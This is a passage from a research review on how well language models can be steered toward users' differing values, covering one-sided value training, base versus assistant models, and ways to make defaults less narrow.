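The low correlations for people who put power first are based on a different judge from the logic scores, so even a clear bias in the logic scores would not explain them. This judge rates how strongly an answer expresses each value, and it would cause the gap only if it failed to detect power or achievement in advice where readers can see them. The check against human readers pooled all the values, so it can't show whether this happens. The Gemini experiment rules out a GPT judge favoring answers from its own model family, but the same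 judge scored all three models and could have missed the same values each time.

Poor wording can make a value seem resistant. Conformity affected the verdicts in the intended direction only after Nie and colleagues rewrote its statements as actions, and Kim and colleagues' prompts hardly changed it. In the advice experiment, though, people who put either kind of conformity first gained 0.38 on Llama, almost exactly the average. Achievement shows the opposite pattern, with large effects in the survey experiment and small gains in the advice experiment. These differences suggest that the method and the task matter at least as much as the value.

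The wording of the value descriptions probably doesn't explain why people who put power first start with low scores, because the unsteered model received no description of their values. The wording could still affect how much steering raises those scores. To test this, researchers could write several accurate descriptions of each value, some about actions and some about attitudes, and try them all on the same dilemmas. Human ratings for each value would show whether the judge's scoring contributed to these results.

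### Can training make a perspective harder to reach?

Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the low scores for personal values reflect their models' prosocial defaults. The starting scores fit this idea but don't establish that training caused the defaults or made them harder to change. To test whether training can have these effects, Dierking and colleagues trained models toward one side of a value conflict.

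The researchers used the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, each with two opposite poles, such as individualism and collectivism. Each question describes an everyday situation and offers two actions, one for each pole. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward each pole, then tested them on new questions, including some about work or family, topics they had left out of the training.

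With a neutral prompt, the models soon chose the trained pole on nearly every question. This happened for both poles of all six dimensions, even when the original model had leaned the other way. At first, the models could still follow an instruction to answer according to the opposite pole, but this ability declined as training continued. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning from preferences all had this effect. The decline came later in open-ended answers.

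For reinforcement learning, a formula shows how a small preference can become a strong default. Suppose that answers from one perspective earn $\Delta$ more reward than answers from another. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the odds of the favored perspective by

$$e^{\beta\Delta}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a weaker pull toward the original model. If the two perspectives start out equally likely and $\Delta$ is 0.5, the favored one reaches 73% when $\beta$ is 2 and more than 99% when $\beta$ is 10. A modest preference for caring advice among the people who rate answers could therefore produce a model that almost always gives it.

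Dierking and colleagues also investigated whether steering failed because models refused to choose an action they knew fit the requested perspective, or because they no longer recognized which action fit. They asked the models to identify the action that matched each pole. Most steering failures occurred on questions where the models also failed this recognition test, and refusal explained only a small share.

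The researchers then briefly trained the final Llama models, which had almost completely lost both abilities, to recognize which action matched which pole. Recognition and steerability both rose to over 90% on new questions, while the trained default mostly remained. So a model can have a strong default and still be steerable. The researchers acknowledge that some of the recovery may come from the similar wording of the recognition and steering prompts.

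The experiment shows that one-sided training can make a perspective harder to reach. It doesn't show that ordinary assistant training does this to power or achievement, because commercial models learn from many kinds of examples and the experiment used Hofstede's dimensions rather than Schwartz's values. A more direct test would compare a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the assistant made from it.

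*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and assistant versions of Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. It tested how well they could use examples in the prompt to adapt to a particular person or source, for instance by predicting someone's next survey answer from earlier ones. The assistant versions were significantly less accurate than the base versions in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. On general ability tests, the assistant versions did better more often than they did worse, so they had not become less capable overall.

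The test closest to Schwartz profiles used individual answers from the World Values Survey. For all three models, the assistant version predicted these answers less accurately than the base model, but only by 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points. The probabilities they assigned differed much more. Gemma's loss rose from 1.50 for the base model to 4.10 for the assistant, which is like lowering the typical probability of the person's actual answer from 22% to less than 2%. An assistant can therefore guess almost as many answers correctly as its base model and still be far too confident in its guesses.

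Base models aren't easier to steer with every method. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) steered OLMo 3 models toward honesty at several stages of training. The base model did not respond, possibly because it had not learned to follow instructions. The assistant branch's score fell from 1.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.3 at the end of training. The score of a branch trained to reason fell from 4.2 to 1.2 after DPO, then rose to 6.4 after reinforcement learning. All these effects are small, but they suggest that some later training reduces steerability and some restores it.

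None of these comparisons involved steering Schwartz values, although *Steering Geometry* found that instruction tuning made the steering vectors' arrangement less like the value circle. Repeating the advice experiment at each training stage of one model, such as OLMo 3, would test the prosocial explanation better. If people who put power first fell behind only after preference training, that training would be the likely cause. If they were already behind in the earliest version that could give advice, the default would more likely come from the model's pretraining text.

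### A starting point or a limit?

Much of the evidence supports treating defaults as a starting point that context can change. Every group in the advice experiment gained from steering, including the people whose priorities were furthest from the model's. Dierking and colleagues argue that a narrow default is acceptable as a fallback if the model adapts once it learns more. For example, an assistant can suggest a recipe with meat until the user mentions being vegan.

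For some users, however, the default can limit how well a model matches their values. People who put caring first got a better match from the prompt alone (0.44) than people who put dominance first got from adapters and the prompt together (0.41). Most users of commercial assistants can't train adapters, so for them the prompt may be the only option. Users whose priorities differ from the default also have to know this and say so to get the suitable advice that other users get without doing anything.

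Some models also keep particular defaults when steered, as Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did when Kim and colleagues prompted them to reject benevolence. This isn't always a failure, because a developer may want a model to refuse to express contempt for other people's well-being. But an average steering score doesn't distinguish a model that refuses to play a cruel character from one that can't give sound advice to someone ambitious. The models in this test and in the advice experiment date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of 2026.

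Developers could also make the default itself less one-sided. Dierking and colleagues propose choosing a target mix of perspectives and penalizing a model in training when its answers stray too far from it. In the ideal solution, the share of each perspective $s$ is proportional to

$$p(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha}$$

where $p$ is the mix that ordinary training would produce, $q$ is the target mix, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the target's influence. If ordinary training would produce a split of 95% to 5%, the target is an even split and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the result is about 81% to 19%. In two preliminary experiments, a practical version of the method moved the mix on one cultural dimension closer to its target while the model learned to favor one side of another. The researchers have yet to test whether it also keeps a model steerable. A more varied default would not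 necessarily help people who put power first, because they need a model that can give them suitable advice whenever they ask for it.
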